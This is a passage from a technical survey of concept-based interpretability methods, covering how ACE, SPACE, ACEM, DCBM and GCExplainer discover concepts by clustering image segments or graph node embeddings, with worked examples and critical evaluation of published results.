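For ImageNet100, the relevant concept list came from GPT-3, and its entropy is clearly lower than that of the Roman law list. For the birds, the relevant list consists of human-chosen attributes, and its entropy is much closer to that of the Roman law list. The vision-language model in this test apparently cannot tell well which wing and belly colours a particular bird has, which is a warning against using it to label them. Low entropy is weaker evidence that a model labels concepts correctly, because a model that consistently mistakes one concept for another would also have low entropy.

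### Correcting concepts that came from CLIP

Interventions are harder when the concept scores come from image-text similarity. In a model trained on human labels, a birdwatcher can correct "red wing" by entering 1 for present, but CLIP's similarity scores have no natural value for "present", and every concept gets some score on every photograph. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such scores as noisy and dense, and says that finding a useful correction among so many concepts is nearly impossible.

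One approach replaces the numerical task predictor with a large language model. For a label-free model, the language model receives the names of the ten highest-scoring concepts, the classes that an ordinary task predictor ranks as most likely, and some solved examples. A user can then type that the bill is orange-red, or mention a crest that was never on the concept list. In a test with human-labelled bird concepts, replacing the predictor raised species accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5% with the same concept predictions. The improvement must therefore come from how the language model uses the concepts, the solved examples and its own knowledge of birds. A reader cannot trace that knowledge as they could read the weights of a linear predictor, and the language model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

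A shorter list of concepts would make corrections easier without a language model. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts with a large pool of concepts found automatically without annotations. It adds them to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing the concept that best explains the cases where the bottleneck still disagrees with an unrestricted classifier. The model can stop after a few concepts on an easy image and use more on a hard one. Across eight image and text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than other annotation-free models and stayed close to the unrestricted classifier's accuracy.

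## Finding concepts by clustering image segments

Nearly all the encoders described so far start from concepts that a person or a language model has named. Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, starts from a trained classifier and photographs of one class. It cuts the photographs into pieces, groups pieces with similar embeddings, and scores how much each group matters to the prediction. People can name the groups afterwards. Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE to explain an existing classifier, but later researchers have used such groups as the concepts of an encoder.

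### Cutting photographs into segments

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to an Inception-V3 network trained on ImageNet, using 50 training images from each of 100 randomly chosen classes. Fifty images per class were enough in their experiments, possibly because the concepts they found appear in many pictures of a class. The small sample favours common concepts, because a feature that occurs in one picture out of 20 would appear in only two or three of the 50, and ACE's later filtering would probably discard it.

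They cut up each image with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. They ran it with 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture objects, parts of objects and textures. That gave 145 segments per image, or 7,250 for a class of 50 images. SLIC doesn't recognise objects, so some segments are meaningless and others contain several things at once. Networks trained to outline objects would have produced cleaner segments, but they needed more computation and most could not work at several resolutions.

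Inception-V3 accepts images of only one size, so ACE surrounds each segment with grey and enlarges it to that size. A square segment from the finest setting covers about 1/80 of the picture, so its sides become about nine times longer. The sides of a segment from the coarsest setting become about four times longer.

The network then computes an embedding of each enlarged segment. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and chose "mixed_8", a late one, as the best compromise between matching textures and matching objects.

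### Grouping the segments with k-means

ACE groups the embeddings with k-means, which divides points into k clusters, where the user chooses k. K-means starts with k initial centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose six segments have the embeddings (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0), (8, 8), (8, 10) and (10, 8), and the algorithm starts with k = 2 and poorly placed centres at (0, 0) and (0, 2). It assigns (0, 2) and the three distant points to the second centre, which moves to (6.5, 7), and the other two points to the first centre, which moves to (1, 0). In the next round, (0, 2) is closer to the first centre and changes cluster. The centres then settle at about (0.67, 0.67) and (8.67, 8.67).

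A new segment at (3, 1) lies 2.4 from the first centre and 9.5 from the second, so it belongs to the first cluster and its code is (1, 0).

K-means assigns every point to a cluster, even outliers. If a seventh segment lies at (20, 0), it joins the second cluster and pulls that centre from (8.67, 8.67) to (11.5, 6.5). ACE therefore keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre. This removes the outlier, but the centre stays shifted unless it is recomputed.

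Ghorbani and colleagues used k-means with 25 clusters and trimming, which gave the best results. They also tried affinity propagation, an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, but it typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. With k-means, the average cluster has 290 segments before trimming. Trimming keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, so each ACE concept describes the core of a cluster.

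ACE next discards clusters that are too rare. It keeps a cluster that meets any of these conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the 50 images.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and it has more than 50 segments.
- It has more than 100 segments.

The size limits must apply before trimming, since trimming leaves at most 40 segments in each cluster. The filter guards against clusters made up of, for example, many patches of grass from one photograph.

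Finally, ACE ranks the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores, which measure how often a small step towards a concept raises the network's score for the class. For police vans, the police lettering scored high and the asphalt did not. For carousels, the lights scored higher than the seats.

### Tests with people and with the classifier

In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the clusters were coherent by showing 30 people six images at a time and asking which one differed from the rest. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants picked the odd image 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones, while guessing would give 17%. The difference is 0.3 of a question per person, so the two kinds of concept were about equally coherent on this test.

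In a second experiment, participants saw four segments from a single concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They agreed less when naming the concepts in one word, although 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most frequent words.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023), a later study by other researchers, found much weaker results when it applied ACE to pictures of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. Online workers who had passed a qualification test accepted 53% of ACE's concept images as good examples. They judged two images from the same ACE concept to be similar only 31% of the time. The figures were 95% and 43% for TesNet, a classifier that learns typical image parts while it trains on class labels.

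Part of the gap between the two studies comes from their different questions. Davoodi and colleagues told workers to accept a patch only if it showed an identifying part of the subject and nothing else, so a clean patch of water would fail even if its cluster were perfectly coherent. The similarity question was also hard, since none of the seven methods exceeded 43%, but it is closer to what an encoder does than the intruder question is. An encoder has to match one new segment to a cluster, while someone looking for an intruder can work out the concept from the other images. The 31% result is therefore more relevant to a developer than the 99% result.

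Ghorbani and colleagues tested the importance scores on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They cut up each image in the same way, assigned every segment to its closest concept, and then added or removed concepts in order of importance. Adding only the top five concepts restored accuracy to roughly 80% of its original level. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

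Removing five concepts can also erase much of the image, leaving holes that make it unlike anything in the training data. To separate this effect from the concepts' importance, the researchers also removed concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance.

They also made 100 images per class by pasting segments from the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network recognised more than 80% of the images for 20 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. These results are far above chance, which is 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, not 0.001% as they report. For classes such as zebras and king snakes, the network apparently needs the animal's pattern but not its shape.

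### Enlarged segments and small defects

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best for classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportions. Ignoring scale can be useful. For example, ACE put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice as large as the other. But scale can matter in other tasks, such as factory inspection, where the size of a hole may determine whether a part is defective.

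In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) tested ACE on industrial images. One classifier recognised cracked concrete with 99.9% accuracy, and cracks were the only feature that separated the two classes. ACE should therefore have found cracks and scored them highly, but about 80% of its concepts contained ordinary concrete, and most of the crack concepts scored close to 0. A score near 0 means that a step towards "crack" lowers the network's score for "cracked", which is hard to believe of a classifier that is almost always right.

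They blame the way ACE prepares the segments. Superpixels follow edges, so they separate a crack from its surroundings, and padding then adds artificial borders. The importance test also has a problem. It compares these padded, enlarged segments with whole random photographs, so the resulting direction may partly represent "padded and enlarged" instead of "crack". A developer can reduce this second problem without changing the rest of ACE by replacing the whole photographs with random segments cut from other images and prepared in the same way.

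Their own method, SPACE, avoids enlargement. It works as follows:

1. Divide each image into a grid of squares and keep the 10% that a saliency map marks as most important.
2. Repeat each square across and down until it fills an image, so that its contents keep their size.
3. Reduce the embeddings to 30 numbers each and cluster them with OPTICS, which looks for dense regions of any shape and does not need a number of clusters.
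4. Score the clusters against random squares from other classes, repeated in the same way.

ACE and SPACE differed most clearly on photographs of cast metal parts, where the defects were mostly pinholes. The classifier had 100% test accuracy. ACE found large areas of metal and yellow lines along an edge, but no pinholes. SPACE found the pinholes, the yellow lines and letters on the back of the part. An expert then explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different letters. The classifier had been using the mould as a clue, which would fail as soon as the factory changed its moulds.

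SPACE will miss a feature larger than its squares, and repeating the squares creates seams that could be mistaken for defects. The comparison with ACE also favours SPACE in some ways. Posada-Moreno and colleagues chose datasets where scale matters, took the embeddings from the last layer before the output instead of an earlier one such as mixed_8, judged by eye which concepts matched the intended task, and compared the share that matched. On photographs of metal nuts, SPACE at some settings returned a single concept, which matched, while ACE with all its resolutions returned about ten, of which half matched. SPACE has the better share there, although ACE returned more matching concepts. The letters on the castings would also count as a failure under this measure, although they were among the most useful discoveries.

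Other researchers have made related criticisms of the segments. *CRAFT* (2022) notes that the value used to fill the area around a segment can introduce bias. *FACE* reports tests on 10,000 ImageNet images that measure how inserting or deleting concepts changes the prediction, and ACE scored substantially lower than methods that represent concepts as directions. Both papers propose competing methods, but their criticisms are consistent with the results on cracks.

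### Hard assignments, separate classes and the choice of k

ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster. A segment at (5, 4) in the earlier example lies 5.5 from the first centre and 5.9 from the second, so its code is (1, 0). A segment at (5, 5) gets (0, 1), although it looks almost the same. A patch of red and white stripes can count as "red" or "striped" but not both. Cutting each image at three resolutions helps somewhat, because the stripes may form one segment and the red patches others. A photograph can also contain many concepts even if each segment contributes only one. Representing concepts as directions avoids the problem more directly, since one segment can then score on several concepts.

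Another difficulty is that ACE runs separately for each class, so the snow behind a husky and the snow behind a wolf become two unrelated concepts. The results therefore do not show that the network may be confusing the animals because of their background. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) ran ACE on 143 ImageNet classes, with ten clusters per class, and then clustered the 1,211 resulting concepts across classes. In these groups, a user could see that zebras and lionfish share stripe concepts.

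Minimising the total squared distance between the points and their centres, as k-means does, cannot determine the number of clusters, k. This total keeps falling as k grows, even when an extra cluster only splits a sensible group. For the six points above, it is 202.7 with one cluster, 10.7 with two, 7.3 with three and 0 with six.

Huang and colleagues choose the default number of groups with the silhouette score, which also measures how well the clusters are separated. For each point, it subtracts the average distance to the other members of its own cluster from the average distance to the nearest other cluster, then divides by the larger of the two averages. With two clusters, these averages are 2 and 12.3 for the point (0, 0), so its score is 10.3/12.3 = 0.84. With three clusters, (2, 0) would be on its own, and (0, 0) would be as far from it as from (0, 2), the other member of its own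 cluster. Its score would fall to 0, so the silhouette score favours two clusters.

ACE's fixed k of 25 can split one idea into several concepts. For one class, it returned calm, wavy and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or the three should be one "ocean" concept. A smaller k would merge them, but could also merge concepts that a person would keep apart. Some clusters were also incoherent, though none of these was among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes.

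The number of segments per image also affects which concepts ACE finds. On the metal nuts, where coloured marks defined one type of defect, Posada-Moreno and colleagues found the red marks with 15 or 200 segments, but not with 50. This suggests that a developer should pool several resolutions, as the original method does, and repeat the search with different settings. A concept that appears in only one run needs more checking than one that appears in all of them.

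### From clusters to an encoder for new images

To score a new photograph with ACE's clusters, a program cuts the photograph into segments, computes their embeddings and marks a concept as present if at least one segment belongs to its cluster. The nearest-centre rule is too loose for this purpose. It assigns every segment to a cluster, so even a picture of something entirely new would appear to contain known concepts.

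*Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (Jain, 2023) counts a segment as part of a cluster only if it falls inside a sphere around the cluster's centre. The sphere's radius is the distance from the centre to the cluster's farthest member. In the example, the new segment at (3, 1) lies 2.4 from the first cluster's centre, beyond its radius of 1.5. It also falls outside the second sphere, so its code becomes (0, 0) instead of (1, 0).

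The radius depends on a single point, so removing outliers is essential. If the segment at (20, 0) stays in the second cluster, that cluster's sphere grows to a radius of 10.7 around (11.5, 6.5). The segment at (3, 1) is 10.1 from this centre, so it counts as showing the second concept even though it is far closer to the first cluster.

Jain's procedure has four stages:

1. For each class, cut up the images at three resolutions, embed the segments with a pretrained network and cluster them as ACE does. No trained classifier exists yet for TCAV to test, so every cluster counts equally.
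2. Cluster the centres from all the classes again with k-means, using as many clusters as the developer wants concepts. If one class has centres at (0.67, 0.67) and (8.67, 8.67) and another at (1, 0.5) and (15, 2), three shared concepts would result. One of them, at (0.83, 0.58), would combine a centre from each class.
3. Label the training images by checking whether their segments fall inside the spheres found for the image's own class.
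4. Train a Concept Embedding Model, which gives each concept a vector as well as a probability, on these labels.

The finished encoder is a neural network that takes whole photographs as input, so it doesn't need to segment new images. But the third stage makes the concept labels depend on the class. If the search finds water for albatrosses but not for wrens, a wren beside a pond gets no "water" label. The encoder can then learn to predict "water" partly from signs that the bird is an albatross, much as an encoder trained on class-level bird labels can predict features that aren't visible in the photograph.

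Jain tested ACEM on the bird photographs and on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task is to add the two numbers. The digit task has 12 true concepts, one for each value from 0 to 5 in each position. The concept alignment score in the table measures how well a model's internal representations match the true concept labels, and higher is better.

| Model | Digit sums right | Digit concept alignment | Bird species right | Bird concept alignment |
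|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 92.8% | 0.95 | 77% | 0.81 |
| Bottleneck, human labels | 93.1% | 0.92 | 76% | 0.83 |
| Concept embeddings, human labels | 95.3% | 0.97 | 80% | 0.86 |
| ACEM | 94.7% | 0.96 | 76% | 0.83 |

On the digits, ACEM comes close to the embedding model trained with human labels, without using any concept labels. However, the ordinary classifier has almost the same alignment score, so the score is weak evidence that ACEM found the right concepts. A further test suggests that ACEM's performance depends heavily on its embeddings. When Jain trained an ordinary bottleneck on the same discovered concepts, it got only 73.5% of the sums right, compared with 93.1% for one trained on human labels. The discovered labels miss much of the information the task requires, and the embedding vectors can supply the rest in a form that a reader cannot check.

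The choice of embedding network also matters, because a small network trained on one narrow task measures visual similarity poorly. Clustering the digit segments using embeddings from such a network, trained only on the addition task, reduced ACEM's accuracy to 89.8% and its alignment to 0.79.

ACEM identifies bird species no better than the ordinary classifier. Jain attributes this partly to concepts that describe the forest or sea behind the bird. One of the concepts for a black-footed albatross appears to be water, which can help identify a seabird but isn't part of the bird. He suggests filtering out background concepts by their size and the number of classes they occur in, or by their TCAV scores in a separately trained classifier. The second filter could fail if that classifier relies on the background.

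### Crops from every class in one set of clusters

Newer methods replace superpixels with models that find objects. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) uses segmentation and detection models to find regions in as few as 50 images per class, then crops a rectangle around each region. CLIP embeds each crop, and k-means groups the crops from all classes, usually into 2,048 clusters. Each cluster centre becomes a concept. This avoids the grey padding and the separate clusters for each class.

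To score a new photograph, they embed the whole image and compare it with every centre, so the scores are graded instead of 0 or 1. If e is the image's embedding and c a centre, the score is

(e · c) / (c · c).

For the segment at (3, 1) in the earlier example, this formula gives 3.0 for the first centre and 0.23 for the second. These scores are less informative than the distances because both centres lie in the same direction from the origin, which makes the first score 13 times the second for every point. The formula distinguishes concepts only by their direction, which suits CLIP better than the example, since CLIP's training compares directions.

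A linear task predictor then learns to identify the class from the scores, with a penalty that favours small weights. The table compares its accuracy with that of a linear classifier on the original CLIP embeddings, using crops from the detection model Mask R-CNN. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Places365 contains scenes.

| Dataset | CLIP embeddings | Discovered concepts |
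|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.9% | 77.8% |
| Places365 | 55.4% | 52.1% |
| Birds | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 85.6% |

The loss in accuracy is small except on ImageNet. But the 2,048 scores outnumber the entries of a CLIP embedding, so the accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, as it was for the random words of Tapli and colleagues. The large number of scores may also explain why the details of the method have little effect on accuracy. With CLIP's largest image encoder, removing the background from the crops changed bird accuracy by about one point or less. Choosing a different 50 images per class changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points. These small changes in accuracy don't show that the clusters themselves are stable or meaningful.

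Prasse and colleagues also tested whether the concepts match what is in the picture. They placed a test image in a two-by-two grid with three others and measured how much of a heat map for the image's top five concepts fell on that image's quarter. The share was 65% on scenes and 34% on birds, compared with 25% for a random spread. They point out that bird species share features such as similar beaks, so a beak concept can reasonably respond to all four birds. The low score on birds therefore gives little evidence that the concepts are right, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

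Each cluster automatically takes its name from the common English word whose CLIP embedding is closest to the cluster's centre, but these names are unreliable. For a hockey scene, the names included "ice" and "stick", but also "thirds", perhaps because a hockey game has three periods. Prasse and colleagues advise readers to give the example crops more weight than the names.

The crops can also mislead. For a correctly classified photograph of an ambulance, the most important concepts included medical items such as a stethoscope, which was not in the picture. CLIP places stethoscopes and ambulances close together because they are related in meaning, so a high score can indicate a related idea instead of a visible object. Before training the task predictor, a developer can delete such a concept by typing a word such as "stone" and removing every centre whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold.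 This works only for concepts the developer already suspects, and it depends on the same CLIP similarities that caused the error.

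## Finding concepts by clustering node embeddings in graph networks

A molecule can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds, and an online discussion as a graph whose nodes are users and whose edges are replies between them. A graph network computes an embedding for every node, so GCExplainer (Magister et al., 2021) clusters the nodes directly, whereas ACE has to cut photographs into segments and enlarge them before clustering.

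### How a graph network describes a node

Each layer of a graph neural network updates a node's embedding by taking a weighted sum of that embedding and those of the node's neighbours, then applying a learned transformation. In the widely used design by Thomas Kipf and Max Welling, the weight between nodes i and j is 1/√(d_i d_j), where d_i is the number of connections node i has, including one to itself.

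In a chain of three nodes, a–b–c, that all start with the value 1, the end nodes have d = 2 and the middle node has d = 3. Each end node receives 1/2 + 1/√6 = 0.91, and the middle node receives 1/3 + 2/√6 = 1.15. The end nodes get the same value because they occupy the same position, although no edge joins them. GCExplainer relies on nodes with similar surroundings ending up close together in the embedding space, wherever they are in the graph. After three layers, a node's embedding depends on everything within three steps of it.

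Some tasks require a label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic. For these, the network adds a pooling step that combines all the node embeddings into one, for instance by averaging them, and predicts the label from the result.

### From clusters to drawings

GCExplainer takes a trained graph network and works as follows:

1. Record the embedding of every node at the last layer that combines neighbours.
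2. Group these embeddings with k-means, without compressing them first. Each cluster is a concept.
3. For each cluster, draw the five nodes closest to the centre, each with every node within n steps of it.
4. Let a person look at the drawings, decide what they have in common, and change k or n if the drawings are hard to interpret.

To explain the prediction for a node, the user finds the cluster its embedding belongs to and looks at that cluster's drawings.

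Magister and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial graphs in which they knew what the network should find. The simplest, BA-Shapes, has 700 nodes. Of these, 300 form a randomly grown base graph, and the rest form 80 "houses" attached to it, each a five-node square with a triangular roof. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the base graph. The nodes have no features of their own, so the network can use only the pattern of connections.

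The drawings showed houses, and some clusters were more specific than the four classes, separating nodes on the side of the house that attaches to the base graph from nodes on the far side. Magister and colleagues had listed eight fine-grained concepts in advance. K-means recovered at most five of them at any one layer from the raw embeddings, and up to six after standard methods compressed the embeddings.

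Two other clustering algorithms, one that merges the closest groups step by step and one that looks for dense regions, recovered no concepts. Both grouped nodes from the same house instead of nodes of the same type, so each cluster described one place in the graph. The comparison is not entirely fair because the number of clusters differed between the algorithms, but it shows how easily clustering can return neighbourhoods instead of concepts.

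### Purity and completeness

Magister and colleagues score the clusters in two ways. The first, purity, measures how alike the drawings in a cluster are, using graph edit distance. This is the smallest number of changes, such as adding or deleting a node or an edge, that turns one graph into another. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means that the drawings are identical. Suppose a cluster has three drawings, two of a plain house and one of a house with an extra node attached. Turning the plain house into the third drawing takes two changes, adding one node and one edge. The three pairwise distances are 0, 2 and 2, so the purity score is their average, 1.33.

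Edit distances take a long time to compute, so the score uses only the three drawings closest to each cluster's centre, and only drawings of up to 15 nodes. It therefore describes the best part of each cluster and leaves out clusters whose drawings are too large.

Completeness measures whether the clusters contain enough information for the task. It is the accuracy, on test nodes, of a decision tree that predicts a node's class from its cluster alone. In effect, the tree learns the most common class in each cluster. If a cluster contains 40 house tops and 10 base nodes, the tree predicts "top" for all 50 and gets 40 right. Magister and colleagues prefer a tree to a linear classifier because cluster numbers are arbitrary and their order has no meaning.

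### Choosing k and n

The scores for BA-Shapes show how the two settings interact. Completeness depends only on k, because n affects the drawings and not the clusters.

| k | Completeness | Purity, n = 1 | Purity, n = 2 | Purity, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

Magister and colleagues recommend k = 10 and n = 2, although three other settings have better purity scores. The perfect score at k = 15 and n = 3 is probably an artefact of the size limit. Three steps from a house node lead into the densely connected base graph, so most drawings exceed the 15-node limit and the average may include very few clusters.

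The score is 1.000 at k = 5 and n = 2, but completeness is 0.154 lower than at k = 10, which means about 20 more mistakes among the roughly 140 test nodes. With so few clusters, nodes of different classes share a cluster, even though the three drawings nearest its centre can still look alike.

The choice between k = 10 and k = 15 is much closer. At n = 2 the larger value gives purer clusters, and completeness differs by about one test node. Magister and colleagues chose 10 because larger values produced several clusters for the same concept. Neither score measures this duplication, but it matters to whoever has to name the clusters.

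The right n depends on what a person needs to see. Two steps from any node of a house reach the whole house. One step from a bottom node shows only that node and its two neighbours, which could be part of any chain. On a set of Reddit discussions, where the task is to tell two kinds of discussion apart, the average purity score with 20 clusters was better for n = 1 (2.056) than for n = 2 (9.000). Magister and colleagues still preferred n = 2, because only the larger drawings let them distinguish users reacting to a topic from experts answering questions. They conclude that the scores can help people choose n but are not enough on their own. The Reddit scores also look unreliable, because the average for n = 1 is 2.056 with 20, 30 and 40 clusters, and different clusterings would be unlikely to have the same average.

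A drawing can also leave out something the network used. The BA-Shapes network has three layers, so each embedding depends on nodes up to three steps away, but the recommended drawings stop at two. Setting n to the number of layers makes the drawing cover everything that could have influenced the embedding, though it may be harder to read.

### Completeness on seven datasets

Magister and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven datasets. Five are artificial and have a label for every node. The other two, one of molecules and one of Reddit discussions, have one label for each graph.

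| Dataset | Completeness | Network accuracy | Average purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.375 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 | 4.923 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | 1.167 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | 3.100 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | 6.968 |
| Reddit | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.400 |

Magister and colleagues give an average completeness of 0.753 in their abstract, but their values for the seven datasets average 0.891. Averaging only the five artificial datasets (0.911) or only the two real ones (0.840) doesn't give the lower figure either. Their appendix also has the network accuracies for BA-Community and BA-Grid swapped. This does not change the conclusions, because with either value, completeness is above the network's accuracy on BA-Grid and far below it on BA-Community.

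BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs, and the network also has to predict which of the two a node belongs to. The network's last layer predicts the classes from the embeddings with at least 95% accuracy, so the low completeness on this dataset comes from information lost in the clustering. K-means splits the embeddings where the distances are largest, and a small difference that matters for the classes can disappear inside a cluster. One cluster, for example, mixed top and bottom nodes of houses.

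The purity scores for the two real datasets are also worse than Magister and colleagues suggest by calling them reasonable. An average of seven changes is a lot for drawings of at most 15 nodes, especially as these are the three most typical drawings in each cluster.

A high completeness score does not guarantee coherent concepts either. On BA-Grid, where small grids replace the houses, the step-by-step merging algorithm also reached 1.000, but Magister and colleagues found its drawings mixed and hard to interpret. Earlier tests with random words showed a similar problem for image models, and *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) reports it on graphs whose nodes carry text. Random concepts predicted the labels reasonably well when there were many, but failed when the set was small or the test data differed from the training data. High completeness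 is therefore more convincing when k is small.

### Predicting the labels or the network

Completeness is slightly higher than the network's own accuracy on BA-Shapes, BA-Grid and Tree-Grid, by about one test node on BA-Shapes and two on Tree-Grid. Magister and colleagues train the tree on the true class labels, so it can be right where the network is wrong. If the network misclassifies every node in a cluster, the tree learns the correct class for that cluster. This raises the tree's accuracy but makes it a less faithful explanation, since a faithful one would repeat the network's mistake.

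Magister and colleagues take the score from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, but the original definition differs from theirs. Yeh and colleagues start from concept directions and compute a score for each direction and each part of the input. A small neural network then learns to turn these scores back into an embedding, and the original network's remaining layers make the prediction from it. If A_c is the best accuracy this achieves, A_n the original network's accuracy and A_r the accuracy of random guessing, then

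completeness = (A_c − A_r) / (A_n − A_r).

A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they are as accurate as the full network. For the tree's accuracy on BA-Shapes, with A_r = 0.25 for four classes, this rescaling alone gives 0.56/0.706 = 0.79 for k = 5 and 0.714/0.706 = 1.01 for k = 10.

Yeh and colleagues use the network's own layers instead of an arbitrary classifier so that the score depends on the model they want to explain. Computing the score this way also takes less compute, because only the small network needs training. If the original network gives a wrong answer for a cluster's embeddings, its remaining layers will often repeat that answer, whereas a separate tree would correct it.

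Their definition still compares predictions with the true labels. Two models could each be right on 90 of 100 nodes but disagree on 20, and the score would still be 1. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the tree's predictions with the network's. Kazhdan's group did this in 2020 when it fitted decision trees to a network's outputs, and *FACE* penalises differences between the original and concept-based predictions while it searches for concepts. A developer using GCExplainer can make the same change by training and testing the tree against the network's predictions.

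Yeh and colleagues also explain why a developer should score a set of concepts as a whole. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows whether all but one of the concepts are present can only guess the answer, so the completeness of the set without the last concept is 0. Adding it raises the completeness to 1.

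Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values from game theory, which average how much each concept adds over every order in which the concepts could be added. With two concepts in the odd-number example, whichever comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each receives 0.5. TCAV could miss both because it measures only the effect of a small step along one direction, and here the effect of one concept reverses depending on the other. Yeh and colleagues also note that a complete set of concepts may still make no sense to people, which may mean that the network relies on something hard to explain.

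### A concept encoder for molecules

In a dataset such as Mutagenicity, each label applies to a whole molecule, but each cluster describes an atom. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, point out that GCExplainer's completeness score predicts a graph's label from the cluster of a single node, which represents the graph poorly. This may explain part of the low score of 0.713 on Mutagenicity. It also makes the Reddit comparison doubtful, because if the score treats every node as a test case, a discussion with 1,000 users would count 100 times as much as one with ten.

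They propose describing a graph by how often each concept occurs in it. If a molecule's six atoms belong to clusters 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and there are four clusters, its concept vector is (3, 1, 2, 0). Recording only whether each concept is present would give (1, 1, 1, 0). The counts matter in one of their test datasets, where the task is to count the star-shaped structures in a graph.

Clustering after the pooling step, which gives one embedding per graph, would avoid the problem, but it worked badly. When Magister and colleagues (2021) ran k-means on raw embeddings from the Reddit data, the pooling layers scored between 0.375 and 0.500 and the layers before them scored above 0.92. These scores contradict their statement that pooling layers gave more complete concepts on this data. In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of structure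 after pooling to averaging, which dilutes the signal from the few nodes that matter. They propose a new network that learns concepts for parts of graphs as it trains.

Barbiero and colleagues had already used the clusters as a working concept encoder in 2023, for the Deep Concept Reasoner, their model that builds a logical rule for each input. They used 4,337 molecules, each labelled as mutagenic or not, with no concept labels. Their procedure was as follows:

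1. Train a graph network with four layers to predict the label.
2. Cluster the atoms' embeddings from before the pooling step into 30 concepts with GCExplainer.
3. Give each atom a list of 30 entries, with a 1 for its nearest cluster and 0 elsewhere.
4. Combine the lists of all the atoms in a molecule into one concept vector. For instance, if a molecule's atoms belong to clusters 2, 2, 7 and 11, marking every cluster that occurs gives a vector with ones at positions 2, 7 and 11.
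5. For each concept in the molecule, also pass on the embedding of the node closest to the cluster's centre, which the model uses to build its rule.

Barbiero and colleagues measure how well the rules predict mutagenicity by the area under the curve, but they show the result only in a bar chart, without a number. The closest published accuracies come from Magister and colleagues, whose network classified 86.9% of the molecules correctly and whose tree reached 71.3% using the cluster of a single atom. Their network had a slightly different design, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the accuracy possible with the 30 concepts.

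Barbiero and colleagues report that many of the rules for mutagenic molecules included phenols, which have a hydroxyl group attached to a carbon ring, or dimethylamines, which contain a nitrogen atom with two methyl groups. They note that these groups can be highly toxic in combination, as in 3-dimethylaminophenols, and take this as a sign that the rules are chemically meaningful.

This is weak evidence. A toxic substance isn't necessarily mutagenic, since it can poison a cell without changing its DNA. Magister and colleagues name different targets for this dataset, a ring of atoms and the group NO₂. The rules are also long. They average 13.57 of the 30 concepts, compared with 4.84 for a decision tree that used the same concept vectors. A rule that contains nearly half of the concepts is likely to include some harmful group by chance. A better test would be to count how often the same groups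 appear in the rules for harmless molecules.

Long rules are also harder to use. Barbiero and colleagues reversed the concepts in each rule one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the model's confidence in its prediction after each change. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.705 for their model and 0.185 for a decision tree, so a reader would have to change many more concepts to alter their model's prediction. They explain that the rules on this dataset give equal relevance to a larger set of concepts.

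Finally, each cluster still needs a name. Barbiero and colleagues drew neighbourhoods of four steps, matching the four layers of their network, and some of the concepts are clear. One is a complex arrangement of carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen atoms that points to mutagenic molecules. They describe another only as showing the importance of the carbon atom. Almost every organic molecule contains carbon, so this description cannot explain why only some molecules are mutagenic, although the cluster itself may contain only carbon atoms in particular surroundings.

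### Testing a name with a function

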